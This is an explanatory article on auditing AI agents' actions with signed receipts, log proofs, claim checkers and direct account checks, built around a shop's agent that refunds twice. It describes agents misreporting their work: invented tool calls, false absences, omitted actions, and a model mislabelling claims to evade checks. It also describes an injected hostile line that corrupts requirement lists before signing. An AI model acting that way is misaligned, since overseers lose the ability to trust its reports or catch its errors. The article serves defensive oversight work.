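`HMAC-SHA256(id | tool_name | input_hash | output_hash | timestamp_ms, SECRET_KEY)`

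The formula for the receipt's code includes neither the result count nor the extracted facts, although Basu says that the code covers the receipt's fields and that any change to the count would invalidate it. Someone who could edit the stored receipts but didn't have the key could therefore change three results to five without invalidating the code. An auditor with the tool's original output could catch this by checking the output against its hash and counting the results again. This weakness matters more for later audits than for checks during the conversation, because the model never handles the full receipts. Adding the two fields to the formula would fix it.

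When the model replies, it also has to label each factual claim with one of six classes and name the receipt that supports it. Basu takes the classes from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, which sorts knowledge by its source. With examples from the shop, they look like this:

| Class of claim | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Direct tool output | "The refund was 40 euros" | Compare it with the facts in the receipt |
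| Inference | "The customer seems annoyed" | Confirm that the facts behind it are in a receipt |
| Comparison | "This refund is larger than the last one" | Confirm that the comparison is valid |
| Outside source | "The maker's website lists a recall" | Confirm that the agent fetched the page |
| Absence | "This order had no earlier refund" | Confirm that the search returned nothing |
| Ungrounded | "Kettles like this often break" | None, so flag the claim |

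The classes are useful because a reasonable inference is neither a proven fact nor an error. If a checker could only pass or fail the claim about the annoyed customer, either result would mislead the shop.

An owner can set the software to block a reply that contradicts a receipt, attach a warning to it or let it through. The shop would probably want to block any reply that misstates a payment, and a warning would be enough for most other errors.

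### How NabaOS performed

Basu tested the system on 1,800 invented replies in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish, 1,200 with a planted error and 600 without. NabaOS caught 91% of the errors, raised false alarms on 4% of the clean replies, and added about 12 milliseconds per reply. The best alternative, a classifier trained on features of the reply, caught 68% with a 10% false alarm rate. Asking the model the same question twice and flagging the differences caught 45%.

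| Planted error | Caught by NabaOS | Caught by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% | 65% |
| A false claim that a search found nothing | 91.3% | 60% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% | 68% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% | 71% |
| An inference stated as fact | 82.3% | 72% |
| A source that the agent never fetched | 78.4% | 58% |

The benchmark has the same number of each type of error, so the overall rate should be the average of this column, which is about 87%, not 91%. The rates for the four languages average about 91%, so the two breakdowns are inconsistent. NabaOS also missed about 6% of the invented tool calls, which is odd because finding one should only require checking whether a receipt exists.

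NabaOS also gives each reply or paragraph a trust level. Claims at the top level, "fully verified", were correct 98.7% of the time, compared with 23.4% for those marked "unreliable". Most errors at the top level came from tools that returned wrong data. These results are encouraging, but their practical value depends on how many claims reach the top level, because a system could achieve 98.7% while verifying only one claim in a hundred.

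The first of three larger reasons for caution is that the errors were synthetic, and most of them correspond directly to a field in the receipt. For example, a wrong count contradicts the recorded count, and an invented call has no matching identifier. Agents' real errors may not correspond to a field so directly. Basu acknowledges that a subtly misleading paraphrase could pass.

NabaOS also relies partly on the model to label its own claims. Models followed the labelling instructions 85–92% of the time, and NabaOS treats an unlabelled reply as ungrounded. A model that labelled every inference as direct tool output could evade some of the checks. The checks for invented calls, wrong counts and false absences work without the labels, which limits what a dishonest model could hide by mislabelling.

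The third problem is that the key sits inside the runtime. Figuera points out that the runtime is within the agent's trust boundary, so its receipts don't protect against a compromised operator. How much this matters depends on who runs the software. NabaOS's documentation describes a system that people host themselves, which makes them both owner and operator. The shop, however, rents its agent from a firm that would hold the key.

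### Valid receipts for unsupported claims

A receipt can be valid and still fail to support the claim attached to it. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) separately measures structural integrity, which means that the claim, source and log are the ones the system recorded, in the right combination, and semantic support, which means that the source backs up the claim.

Integrity requires more than genuine records, because someone can combine them wrongly. Suppose the shop's agent handles two returns and the payment service confirms only the second. Someone could attach that confirmation to the claim about the first return. The claim, the confirmation and the log would all be genuine, but the confirmation would be for the wrong return.

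Hu and colleagues prevent this by hashing everything together. Simplified, their formula is

`D_joint = H(D_exec || h_c || anchor || H_R || H_m)`

D_exec is a hash of all events, in order, up to the agent's answer, and h_c is a hash of the claim. The anchor records where the claim appears in the agent's output. H_R covers the source passages, with their positions and quotations, and H_m covers details of the run, including the version of each source. Moving a claim to another source, run or version changes at least one of these parts, so the joint hash no longer matches.

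The researchers tested the checker on 1,280 substitutions of ten kinds, and it caught 1,275. The main alternative stored citations and a log separately and linked them with a shared run number. It caught only 22.7% of the claims that the researchers had moved from one record to another, while the joint hash caught 99.2%.

Another test made ten changes to each of 16 valid receipts. The checker rejected all 144 structural changes, such as an altered quotation or a reordered event. The other 16 changes introduced claims that the source did not support. The checker accepted all of them because its test for support, which was deliberately crude, passed any claim if at least half of its words appeared in the source.

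They then compared better tests of support on 384 pairs of claims and source passages that people had labelled:

| Check | Unsupported claims accepted | Supported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Valid receipt only | 93.8% | 99.0% |
| Shared words | 32.3% | 88.5% |
| Small model trained to judge whether one text implies another | 14.6% | 87.0% |
| Language-model judge | 12.0% | 88.5% |
| Fixed rules for conflicts | 7.3% | 85.4% |

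The fixed rules reject a claim if it contains a number, name or date that is missing from the source, or if the claim and the source contain opposite words from a list, such as "opened" and "closed". These rules would suit the shop, because a claim about a 40-euro refund would fail against a reply that mentions only 80 euros. They also did slightly better than the language-model judge on kinds of wording that the researchers had held back while developing the rules. The rules accepted 9.4% of unsupported claims there, and the judge accepted 12.5%.

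A test with working agents showed the same division of roles. Adding receipts alone left the acceptance rate for unsupported claims unchanged at 28.8%. The fixed rules alone reduced it to 9.1%, and using both reduced it to 7.5%. An owner who buys a receipt system but never checks what the claims mean should therefore expect to accept unsupported claims at the same rate as before.

These receipts contain hashes but no signatures, and Hu and colleagues assume the recorder is honest. An operator who controlled the recorder could invent the events and compute a matching joint hash. The 384 pairs compare claims with text passages, so the error rates could differ for payment records.

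### Results on live tool calls

Synthetic tests may make these checks look better than they are. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) tested one system on both a fixed benchmark and live tool calls. In this system, a separate program sits between the agent and its tools, signs a receipt for each call, and distinguishes calls that succeeded from those that failed, crashed or never ran.

A small language model checks the agent's reply for claims of completed actions before the user sees it. A second step looks for a receipt of a successful call that matches the claimed type of action and details such as a file name or an email address. If the agent claims that it sent an email and the only matching receipt records a failure, the system rejects the reply and prompts the agent to correct it.

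| Test | Accuracy | False claims caught | Honest replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 benchmark cases | 93.2% | 96.7% | 10.2% |
| 60 live cases | 76.7% | 96.2% | 38.2% |

The system caught 25 of the 26 false claims in the live cases but also flagged 13 of the 34 honest replies. Six of those 13 involved tools whose names it did not recognise. In the other seven, the agent truthfully reported that it had tried something and failed. An owner would find these seven errors especially annoying, since an agent should report its failures.

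Receipts helped. Without them, accuracy on the live cases was 58.3%, and 70.6% of the honest replies raised an alarm. But the specialised checker had no clear advantage over a general language model given the same receipts. One such model, with 12 billion parameters, scored 80.0% on the live cases, and the difference between its score and the specialised checker's could easily be due to chance. The specialised checker is much cheaper to run because it needs no graphics processor.

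With only 60 live cases, none of these rates is precise. Still, the rise in false alarms from 10% to 38% suggests that an owner shouldn't rely on benchmark figures for NabaOS either until someone has tested it on live calls.

### Actions that no claim mentions

These systems mostly start with the agent's claims and look for evidence. If the agent reports one refund of 40 euros in its final message, a checker could match that claim to a genuine receipt and stop there. Finding the second refund, which the agent never mentioned, requires starting with the receipts and checking them against the agent's claims.

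*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) recommends comparing the two records in both directions, as Vispute and Kadam's reconciler does. In one of the paper's examples, the agent's log lists three emails and an independent gateway's record lists four, so the auditor finds the missing email only by starting from the gateway's record.

Basu notes that NabaOS can find receipts that the agent's reply doesn't cite, so it could flag the second refund. But none of the benchmark's six error types is an action left out of the reply, so the 91% detection rate does not measure how well NabaOS catches these omissions. An audit agent for the shop should list every refund receipt before reading the agent's message.

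### Errors made before signing

An audit agent's rules can also be wrong. The shop might write its refund policy in ordinary language and have a language model convert it into rules that a program can check. If the model keeps the price limit but drops the limit of one refund per order, a signature will protect the faulty rules from tampering, and both refunds for the same order will pass.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, studied groups of agents that pass a user's requirements to one another. One agent extracted the requirements from the request, quoting the original words for each. Ordinary code signed the list and later checked the group's final decision against it. In tests with Qwen3-8B, the code caught 78.7% of the decisions that violated a requirement, compared with 59.0% for a language-model checker given the same runs.

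The code missed violations because some of the lists were wrong. When the researchers supplied a correct list, the code let no violating decision through. Signing also worked as intended against changes in transit, and no altered list led to a violation.

An attacker who acted before the code signed the list was much more successful. Adding one hostile line to what the first agent read raised the share of runs that ended in a violating decision from 14.6% to 37.5% with Qwen3-8B, and from 16.7% to 97.2% with gemma-4-12b. In every violation under attack, the list was already corrupt when the code signed it.

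Chen and colleagues then tried an extra check on the list before signing. It blocked all of these attacks but also refused 11% to 46% of harmless requests, depending on the model. The test favoured the check, because they had built its word lists from the same attacks.

The shop has an easier task than these agents because its refund rules rarely change. Someone at the shop can check the machine-readable version against the written policy once and approve it before anyone signs it.

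## Receipts signed by the service the agent called

The payment service received both refund requests, regardless of what the agent wrote in its trace or what the operator later did to the log. If the service signed a receipt for each request with its own key, the operator could withhold a receipt but could not forge or alter one. Figuera argues that the called service is the right party to sign because it observes the request directly and is separate from both the agent and the company that runs the agent.

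Figuera compares this to Apple's Find My network, in which passing iPhones report the position of a tag that has no internet connection. Similarly, the services an agent calls would report its actions, so the owner would not have to rely on the agent's own account of them.

The argument depends on the service being separate from the operator. If the operator runs the mail server itself, it also controls the server's signing key, so the receipts are no better evidence than the operator's own log. An auditor has to find out who runs each service before relying on its signature.

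### Sello, step by step

Figuera's protocol is called Sello, and the draft discussed here dates from 30 May 2026. It uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a public key but only the holder of the matching private key can read it. For the shop's refund, it would work like this:

1. The agent presents an authorisation token to the payment service. The token is a signed file that contains the shop's public encryption key and can also list the logs that should receive the receipts.
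2. The payment service checks the signature of whoever issued the token, and then pays the refund or refuses it.
3. It writes a receipt with an identifier for the agent, the type of action, hashes of the request and the reply, the result (success, error or denied) and the time.
4. It encrypts the receipt with the shop's public key and signs the encrypted version with its own private key.
5. It sends the signed receipt to a transparency log, which is an append-only public log whose operator cannot quietly rewrite its history. The log returns a proof that it contains the receipt.

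The token carries the encryption key because the payment service usually has no other way to know who owns the agent. If the agent supplied the key itself, a compromised agent could supply the wrong one, and the shop could not read its own receipts. The issuer's signature on the token prevents that substitution, but only if the operator cannot issue valid tokens itself, so the shop should control who issues them.

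To read the receipts, the shop needs an exact copy of the token. It hashes the token and asks each log for the entries that carry this hash. For each entry, the shop then makes five checks:

1. The log address in the entry matches the log that returned it.
2. The proof of inclusion matches the log's current root hash, which independent witnesses have also signed.
3. A registry of services lists the key that signed the entry.
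4. The signature is valid under that key.
5. The shop's private key decrypts the contents.

The shop accepts a receipt only if all five succeed. In the refund example, it would find two valid receipts from the payment service, both marked as successes. It would also see any refused requests, so it could learn that the agent had attempted a forbidden payment.

An audit agent still needs the original request and reply to read the amounts, unless the payment service includes the amounts in an optional field. It also has to get the audited agent's plan from the operator.

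Anyone can still see which service signed an entry and the hash of the token, so an outsider who can't read the receipts could count how often the payment service signed for a particular token. If the shop loses its private key, nobody can read the receipts.

### Log time and stolen keys

Each receipt contains the service's timestamp, and the log adds its own timestamp when it records the entry. Sello uses the log's timestamp to decide whether a receipt signed with a revoked key still counts.

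Suppose someone steals the payment service's signing key on 3 March, and the service revokes it on 10 March. On 12 March, the thief signs a false receipt and dates it 1 March. An auditor who relied on that date would accept the receipt, but the shop rejects it because the log shows that it arrived on 12 March, after the revocation. Receipts logged before 10 March remain valid, so a service can also retire an old key without invalidating years of records.

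A format without a log has no such defence. *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026), an Internet-Draft from August, acknowledges that a stolen key casts doubt on receipts with earlier dates and that its format can't distinguish genuine receipts from forged ones. It lists an append-only log and third-party witnesses among possible remedies.

Log time limits the damage, but false receipts that reached the log between 3 and 10 March would still count. The service could move the revocation date back to 3 March if it knew when the theft happened, but the shop would then also lose that week's genuine receipts. Owners may also keep a copy of the registry for up to 24 hours, so some could accept the revoked key for another day. And a service that sends its receipts to the log in the background, as Figuera suggests, might sign a genuine receipt just before the revocation and log it just after, so the shop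 would reject it.

The registry that maps keys to services is a signed file from a single trusted party, which Figuera describes as a stopgap.

### Assumptions and costs

Figuera assumes that an attacker may control the agent, the operator's machines and the network between them, but doesn't hold any service's signing key or the owner's private key. At least one of the services the agent calls must also be honest. One honest service may not be enough for the shop, because an honest mail server can't show how many refunds a dishonest payment service paid. The service whose action is in dispute has to be honest.

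The security analysis is informal. It relies on the known strength of standard signatures and encryption, without a proof for the whole protocol. Figuera compares Sello with seven other receipt systems on four properties: signing by the called service, encryption to the owner, publication in a public log, and a way for the owner to find the receipts. Only Sello has all four, but Figuera chose the properties and designed Sello around them. At least one entry in the comparison table is doubtful. Signet, a tool for signing agents' calls, gets a "no" for signing by the called service, although the paper's text describes Signet servers that sign their responses with their own keys.

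Sello is cheap to run:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Size of a complete receipt | 467 bytes |
| Time for the service to create one | About 0.45 milliseconds (median) |
| Time for the owner to check one | About 0.28 milliseconds (median) |
| Time to check 100,000 in a batch | About 32 seconds |

Figuera measured these times on a laptop, with a mock log inside the same program and no network. A real log would add a network trip and possibly a wait while it processes a batch. Little of this would delay the agent, because the service can answer first and submit the receipt afterwards.

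### Dishonest services and replayed receipts

A payment service that colludes with the operator can sign a receipt for something that never happened, and nothing in the receipt will show that it is false. Figuera suggests comparing receipts across services, since a real transaction that involved several of them should have left a receipt with each. A missing receipt is a useful hint of forgery but weak proof. In the example, the second refund was real, but the agent sent only one email, so the mail server has no receipt to match it. An auditor who treated every uncorroborated receipt as a forgery would dismiss the refund that the shop needs to find.

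A service can also replay an event by encrypting and signing an old one again, so Sello counts receipts as a single event if they have the same signing key, token, action type, request hash, reply hash and timestamp to the nearest second. A dishonest service could get around this rule by changing the timestamp by a second.

The rule could also hide a real double refund. If the agent sent two identical requests within the same second and the service returned identical replies, the shop's software would count only one refund. Payment services often put a different transaction number in each reply, so the reply hashes would differ, but the shop should confirm this before it relies on the rule.

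Even an honest service has an interest in avoiding blame for its own errors. Suppose the agent sent one request and a software fault made the payment service pay it twice. The service could sign two receipts and blame the agent. With Sello alone, the shop would have no signed request from the agent to compare with the receipts.

### Requests signed by the agent as well

Signet, an open-source tool for agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), has both sides sign. willamhou, in *Is that MCP request actually from your AI agent*, explains how the tool moved from one signature to two. In the first version, the agent signed each request and nobody checked the signature. By version 0.4, an exchange worked like this:

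1. The agent signs the name of the tool and a hash of the parameters.
2. The server checks the signature, whether it trusts the key, the age of the request, the intended server, the tool's name and the parameters.
3. The server carries out the request and signs a record that contains the agent's signed request and a hash of the response.

This would settle who caused the double refund, as long as each request carried its own time or number. If the payment service could produce two signed requests, the operator's software sent both. If it could produce only one, the service was probably at fault. The server would also reject a call whose parameters changed after the agent signed it, so it could catch changes like the one from London to Manchester in Gurram's experiment.

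willamhou writes that neither side can deny such a record, but that holds only if different parties control the two keys. Signet's documentation offers the signing of server responses for cases "when you control both sides". Since version 0.9, Signet has also included a proxy that writes both signatures to a local log without any change to the server. An operator that ran this proxy would hold both keys, so the shop needs the payment service itself to run the signing code. The agent's key has a similar limit, because it shows what the operator's software sent and not necessarily what the model asked for.

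### Refunds that the service accepts and the shop forbids

A receipt from the payment service shows that a request arrived and how the service responded. A success response suggests that the token was valid, since the service checks the token first. But the service has no information about the shop's limit of one refund per order, so it treated both refunds as valid.

Some formats record more about permission. In the architecture by Kuehlewind and Birkholz, a service's record can include the permission in force when the action happened and a link to the instruction or approval that led to it. They point out that ordinary logs often record only that a payment took place. Farley (2026), in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, proposes receipts for the access decision itself, which identify whoever made it and include the result of the policy check. These records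 would help an auditor find out who allowed the second refund, but they wouldn't show that allowing it was sensible. Also, according to Figuera, the reference software for Farley's format is a proxy that signs on behalf of its operator.

Many of an agent's actions also never leave the operator's machines. In the refund example, outside evidence covers the steps unevenly:

| Planned step | Who could sign from outside | What the receipts would show |
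|---|---|---|
| Read the order | The order system, if the operator doesn't run it | One request for the order |
| Check the refund policy in a local file | Nobody | Nothing |
| Refund 40 euros | The payment service | Two successful refunds |
| Email the customer | The mail server, if the operator doesn't run it | One message accepted, though perhaps not delivered |

Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose that local tools, such as the file system, record requests in the same way as remote services. That protects the record from the agent's mistakes, but on a rented server the operator still controls the record. The shop could get better evidence by keeping the refund policy on its own server, which would log each time the agent fetched it. The operator might then doubt that log, because the shop controls it.

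### Why a service would sign

Figuera puts Sello's adoption in 2026 at zero and says that services currently have no reason to issue these receipts. In June, after the May draft, Sello released a Python package that lets a programmer add receipts to a service's functions with one extra line each. The package's example uses a mock calendar and a log on the programmer's own machine, and its page does not name any service that uses it.

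Figuera suggests three things that could change this, the first of which is regulation. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk systems, and their deployers must keep the logs for six months. But those duties don't cover a payment service that the system calls, so regulators would also have to prescribe a receipt format. Figuera notes that a service could encrypt each receipt to a regulator's key as well as the owner's, so that the regulator could read it without the owner's help.

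Services might also sign if receipts became a condition of getting paid, or if customers would pay more for services that issue them. Figuera expects customers' willingness to pay more to develop slowly, because owners would first have to learn why receipts matter. Making receipts a condition of payment looks like the most promising route, since designers of payment protocols already have reason to want signed records for settling disputes.

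### Signed receipts in payment protocols

The closest match is AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification for purchases by agents. The user signs a mandate that either approves one purchase or sets limits for the agent's purchases. The merchant must respond with a checkout receipt, and the payment processor must return a signed payment receipt. Each receipt refers to the hash of the mandate it answers. Someone investigating a dispute can therefore compare the purchase with what the user allowed, which isn't possible with a Sello receipt alone.

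The payment receipt also goes to the company that supplied the user's payment details, so a copy exists outside the agent. AP2 does not specify how long anyone must keep these records or how an auditor would retrieve them. It also lets one company fill several or all of the roles, in which case the receipts would no longer come from independent parties.

AP2 has a rule against an error much like the double refund. An agent must not present a mandate that sets limits again unless it has received a rejection, so that it can't use one mandate to approve several purchases. But the rule is an instruction to the agent, which the specification elsewhere treats as a potential attacker. AP2 also describes purchases rather than refunds, so the shop couldn't use it as it stands. In the related Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), the merchant signs the checkout terms, and the platform's signature then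 covers the merchant's.

Another protocol, x402, lets programs pay for individual web requests. In an optional extension described in x402's *Signed Offers & Receipts*, the server signs an offer when it asks for payment and a receipt when it delivers. The documentation presents the receipt as proof of delivery, but the receipt contains only the web address, the payer's wallet, the payment network, the time and, optionally, a hash that identifies the transaction. Because the receipt doesn't include a hash of the content, a server could deliver an empty page and issue the same receipt.

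The receipt also omits the amount, so an auditor has to find it in the matching offer. x402's check compares the address, the network and the payer, and confirms that the receipt is less than an hour old. If the server had quoted two prices for the same address, the receipt could match either offer. A transaction hash would help resolve this, but the extension leaves it out by default to protect privacy. The documentation also warns that a server can later remove its key from the public file that lists it, so an auditor who checks after that won't find it.

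The refund format proposed in *x402-refund-receipt* (2026), an Internet-Draft from May, would suit the shop better. It records the outcome as a category, such as partial or rejected, and includes a reference derived from the content of the original payment. Two receipts for completed refunds with the same reference would reveal the shop's problem, even without the amounts.

These are all specifications, so they don't show how many services issue the receipts. But they suggest that merchants and payment companies may start signing receipts for their own purposes before anyone persuades them to do it for auditors.

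### Saved web sessions as evidence

Most agents reach outside services over HTTPS, which uses a protocol called TLS to encrypt the connection and confirm the server's identity. *PDFS* (2018), a paper on feeding web data to blockchain programs, explains that TLS was not designed to produce evidence for third parties, and that neither side can prove to one what the other sent. A saved TLS session is therefore not proof of what the payment service replied.

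The server's certificate identifies it at the start of the connection, but after that both sides protect the data with shared secret keys. The client therefore knows the key that the server uses to authenticate its data and can invent a transcript that looks genuine, as TLSNotary, an open-source project that tries to solve this problem, points out. An HMAC has the same weakness because it also uses a shared key. If the operator saved a session that shows one refund, the shop could not tell whether the payment service had sent it.

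TLSNotary and similar systems, often called zkTLS, add another party to the connection while it is open. The service doesn't have to change anything or even know that the extra party is there. *TrustedARI* (2026), a paper on routing agents' requests, divides most of these systems into two groups by the extra party's role.

In notary mode, the client and a verifier jointly hold the client's secret keys. They use multi-party computation (MPC), which lets two parties compute a result together without showing each other their secrets. Neither can complete the session alone, so the client can't invent a transcript, but only the client can read the messages. Afterwards, the verifier signs a short commitment to the transcript. The client can then reveal the amount and order number to an auditor while hiding its password.

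In proxy mode, the verifier relays the encrypted traffic between the client and the server. The client then gives a zero-knowledge proof that the text it reveals matches that traffic.

### Whom these proofs ask the owner to trust

According to TLSNotary (2026), someone who runs the verifier during the session doesn't have to trust anyone else, while anyone who checks the session later has to trust the verifier that took part, usually called a notary. Proxy mode adds the risk that an attacker could fool the verifier by redirecting its connection to an impostor server (TLSNotary, *Proxy Mode*).

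The shop could run the verifier itself for every session. That would convince the shop, but not a court or an insurer, since the shop could have colluded with whoever ran the client. The shop and the operator would need an independent notary to produce evidence that others will accept.

In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) apply these proofs to agents whose operators may be dishonest. An auditor checks the notary's signature, confirms that the session was with the right server, and compares the request and reply with the agent's declared configuration. To avoid depending on one notary, Grigor and colleagues suggest splitting the role among several organisations or running the notary in a hardware enclave. They assume that the service behaves correctly, so if the payment service sent a false reply, the proof that it sent that reply would still be valid.

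Unlike most signed receipts, these proofs can contain the reply itself and not just its hash, so an audit agent could read that the service paid 40 euros for a particular order. But they depend on the operator's cooperation instead of the service's. The operator's software makes the connection, so the operator has to run the proof system and hand over the results. It could leave out the session with the second refund.

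*TrustedARI* notes that when an intermediary builds requests on the agent's behalf, most notary-mode systems would require that intermediary to see the messages in plain text.

### What TLS proofs cost

In TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026), published in May, a 1-kilobyte request with a 2-kilobyte reply took this long:

| Connection | Notary mode | Proxy mode |
|---|---|---|
| Cable | 14.5 s | 1.6 s |
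| Mobile 5G | 10.4 s | 1.6 s |
| Fibre | 3.6 s | 1.0 s |

Notary mode is slow mainly because the client has to upload about 30 megabytes before the connection to the server begins. That takes about 52 seconds at 5 megabits per second but about one second at a gigabit. The client and the notary also exchange about 40 rounds of messages, so a distant notary adds delay. Software updates have helped only a little so far. TLSNotary's *alpha.14 Performance Improvements* (2026) reported in January that the new version was 8–10% faster than the previous one outside a web browser.

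TLSNotary would add less delay for most commercial agents, which run in data centres, than it does over home and mobile connections. Grigor and colleagues tested it on cloud machines with a notary a few milliseconds away. The first call to each of five language models took 0.6 to 1.1 seconds longer than a direct call. By the 32nd call in a conversation, calls took 1.9 to 7.9 times as long as direct ones. They describe the overhead as typically under three times, but by then it had exceeded that for four of the five models.

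The delay grew because each call to a language model sends the whole conversation again. A refund request doesn't do that, so the shop's delay would probably be closer to that of the first call, at about an extra second per refund, plus some time to set up the session. That delay seems reasonable for evidence about a payment, though probably not for every file and web page that an agent reads.

An alternative with less overhead sends the traffic through a proxy in a hardware enclave, which added at most about 20% in the same tests. The enclave handles everything in plain text, including any passwords, so Grigor and colleagues recommend it for public data such as price feeds. TLSNotary itself has two modes, and the project recommends notary mode when the stakes are high and the client may be dishonest, as in a dispute over refunds.

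PSE, the group that develops TLSNotary, plans to release the first production-ready version in the second half of 2026. It has paused work on support for TLS 1.3, the newest version of the protocol, so the shop should check which TLS versions its payment service accepts before asking an operator to use TLSNotary.

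## Missing receipts, and asking the service directly

Suppose the shop searches the transparency log and finds one receipt from the payment service, for one successful refund. The receipt passes all five of Sello's checks, but the service paid twice. The shop's record lacks completeness, the property that a record contains every relevant action. Checking the receipts in the record won't reveal the missing one, because they are all genuine.

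A receipt can be missing because the agent acted without calling a service that signs receipts, because the service never issued one, or because the log holds the receipt but did not return it, and each case needs a different remedy.

### Actions that reach no signing service

A service can sign only for the requests it receives. If the agent calls no signing service, there are no receipts, and the owner can't tell whether the agent did nothing or took actions that left no receipt. Figuera calls this the suppression attack. The policy check in the refund example has this problem because the policy is a local file. A refund through a second payment provider that doesn't issue receipts would have it too.

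The agent might also use a token that the shop has never seen. Sello finds receipts by the hash of the token, so the payment service would file receipts for that token under a different hash. The shop would search for the token it knows about, find one refund and have no reason to look further. This is another reason for the shop to control who issues tokens.

Figuera suggests comparing receipts with the agent's own trace. If the trace lists a call that no receipt confirms, he concludes that either the agent is lying or the service is colluding. But the service may simply have failed to issue the receipt, or the log may have failed to return it. The comparison also can't find an action missing from both records, such as a second refund that the agent left out of its trace and sent through a provider that doesn't sign receipts.

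The shop can narrow this gap, though receipts can't close it, by limiting what the agent can reach and running a local interceptor for the rest. Before the agent starts work, the shop should also list each kind of action and where the evidence for it will come from. An audit will fail on any action with no listed source, such as the policy check.

### Receipts that a service never issues

In Sello, the payment service pays the refund before it writes the receipt. If its software crashes in between, the refund has been paid but will never appear in the log. The same happens if the service sends receipts to the log in the background and one gets lost. A service could also withhold a receipt, for example to hide its own double payment.

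The service could instead send the log a signed note of each request before acting on it, much as Rhodes and Kang's effector waits for the recorder's acknowledgement. A crash would then leave a note with no result, which an auditor could investigate. But the service would have to wait for the log before every payment, and payments would stop if the log went offline. Few payment companies would accept these delays and outages to help an auditor.

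Numbering the receipts takes less work. Sello leaves an optional part of each receipt for the service's own use, and the payment service could put a counter there for each token. If the shop found receipts 1 and 3, it would know that receipt 2 was missing. It would not notice a missing receipt at the end of the series, just as a hash chain doesn't show that its last entries have been cut off. The counter also works only if the service numbers every request, so it catches lost receipts better than deliberate omissions.

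Figuera sketches another remedy, heartbeat receipts. The token would name certain services as anchors, and each anchor would issue a signed receipt at regular intervals, whether or not the agent had called it. If the heartbeats stopped during a session, the owner would suspect that someone was suppressing receipts. Sello doesn't include this feature. The operator could also block the heartbeats, so Figuera suggests sending some of them directly to the owner, which would partly address the problem.

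Missing heartbeats would be weaker evidence than he suggests, because an ordinary outage would also stop them. Plain heartbeats would also keep arriving if a single refund receipt were missing. They would be more useful if each one included the number of receipts the service had issued for the token so far. The shop could then compare that total with the number it had found, which would also reveal receipts missing from the end of the series.

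Heartbeats would add a lot of data, most of it recording only that nothing had happened. Figuera doesn't specify an interval, but one per minute would produce 1,440 a day for each token at each anchor. If each were the size of an ordinary Sello receipt, 467 bytes, that would be about 0.67 megabytes a day, or 670 megabytes for a service with a thousand active tokens.

### Receipts that the log does not return

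Even if the payment service signed and published both receipts, the shop may see only one. In Figuera's example, a log holds twenty matching receipts and returns ten. Each of the ten has a valid signature and proof of inclusion, so all of them pass every check. A proof of inclusion shows that a particular receipt is in the log, but not that the log returned every receipt that matches the owner's search.

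A search of the log may miss a receipt because the log's operator left it out, by accident or on purpose, or because the search index doesn't cover it. Figuera notes that Rekor, the public log Sello uses for reference, does not index every field in a receipt's header, so a search by token hash may need extra software. Sello's tool for searching Rekor carries a warning that it helps find receipts but does not prove it has found them all.

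The owner may also search the wrong log. Each receipt contains the address of its log, but an owner who hasn't found the receipt can't see that address. If the token doesn't name a log, each service chooses one by its own policy, and the shop has to ask the service which log it uses.

Figuera lists three remedies:

| Remedy | What it adds | What it costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed exhaustive results | The log signs a statement that it has returned every match as of a certain log size | The log can still sign a false statement |
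| Scanning the whole log | The owner downloads every entry and searches them itself | Large downloads and storage |
| Several logs | The service publishes each receipt in more than one independent log | More work for the service, and the owner has to search them all |

If a signed exhaustive result is false, it can become evidence against the log. Suppose the log signs a statement that only one of its first million entries is a matching receipt. If a second matching receipt later turns up at position 900,000, the shop can use the log's signature to prove the statement false. But someone has to find that receipt first. Figuera points to a draft from an IETF working group as a step towards such signed results, which Sello does not yet include.

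Scanning the whole log is the only one of the three that doesn't rely on search results from the log. The shop recomputes the root hash from the entries it has downloaded and compares it with the root that independent witnesses have signed. If the two match, no entry is missing. At 467 bytes each, 100 million receipts would be about 47 gigabytes, but after the first download the shop would need only the new entries. The shop also wouldn't have to reveal which token it was interested in. A small shop could pay an outside company to do the scan, but would have to trust that company's search.

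If each receipt goes to several logs, one dishonest log can't hide it unless all the others hide it too. In Sello's current format, the service would have to sign a separate version for each log, because the log's address is part of the signed header and the owner rejects a receipt whose address doesn't match. Sello's rule for duplicates would then count the versions as a single event. Signing takes under half a millisecond, so signing three versions would take less than 1.5 milliseconds. The logs need different software as well as different owners, because the same indexing fault could otherwise hide the receipt in all of them.

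None of these remedies can recover a receipt the service never issued, so an owner who needs a complete record of payments needs a source other than receipts.

### Reading the payment statement

The shop can find the second refund by logging in to its payment service account and reading the statement. In a direct check like this, the auditor uses its own access to query the service's records or current state. The service doesn't have to sign anything or adopt a new protocol.

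A statement with balances also lets the shop check whether any transactions are missing. Suppose the account held 1,000 euros before the session and 920 euros afterwards, with no other activity. If the operator's copy listed only one 40-euro refund, the balance should be 960 euros, and the 40-euro difference would show that something was missing. The operator could also change the closing balance in its copy, so the shop should get the statement from the payment service itself.

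For the whole refund task, direct checks would give the auditor this evidence:

| Question | Where the auditor looks | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| What did the customer pay? | Order system | 40 euros for the kettle |
| How many refunds did the service pay? | Payment statement | Two refunds of 40 euros |
| Did the agent email the customer? | Mail server's record of sent messages | One message |
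| Did the agent check the refund policy? | No outside record | Nothing |

The first two rows alone show that the agent broke the shop's rule of one refund per order. To find out why the agent sent the second request, the auditor also needs the agent's trace and the operator's log.

A direct check is only as good as the auditor's access:

- **Separate credentials.** The shop needs its own login or a read-only key that neither the operator nor the agent controls. If the operator opened the payment account in its own name, the shop may have nothing to log in to, so the two should settle this in their contract.
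- **An authentic connection.** The auditor should connect to the payment service at an address it already knows, and not through the operator's proxy. A screenshot or an exported file from the operator is not a direct check.
- **Records that the operator cannot edit.** A payment company's ledger normally meets this condition. A mailbox may not, because an agent with permission to send messages may also have permission to delete them.

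The auditor's own software can also bring back the retrieval gap. Many services return long lists one page at a time, so a program that reads only the first page will miss the rest, even if the service's responses are accurate. The program should read until the service reports no more entries, then compare the total with the balance. It also has to cover the right accounts and dates, since a refund sent shortly before midnight may appear on the next day's statement.

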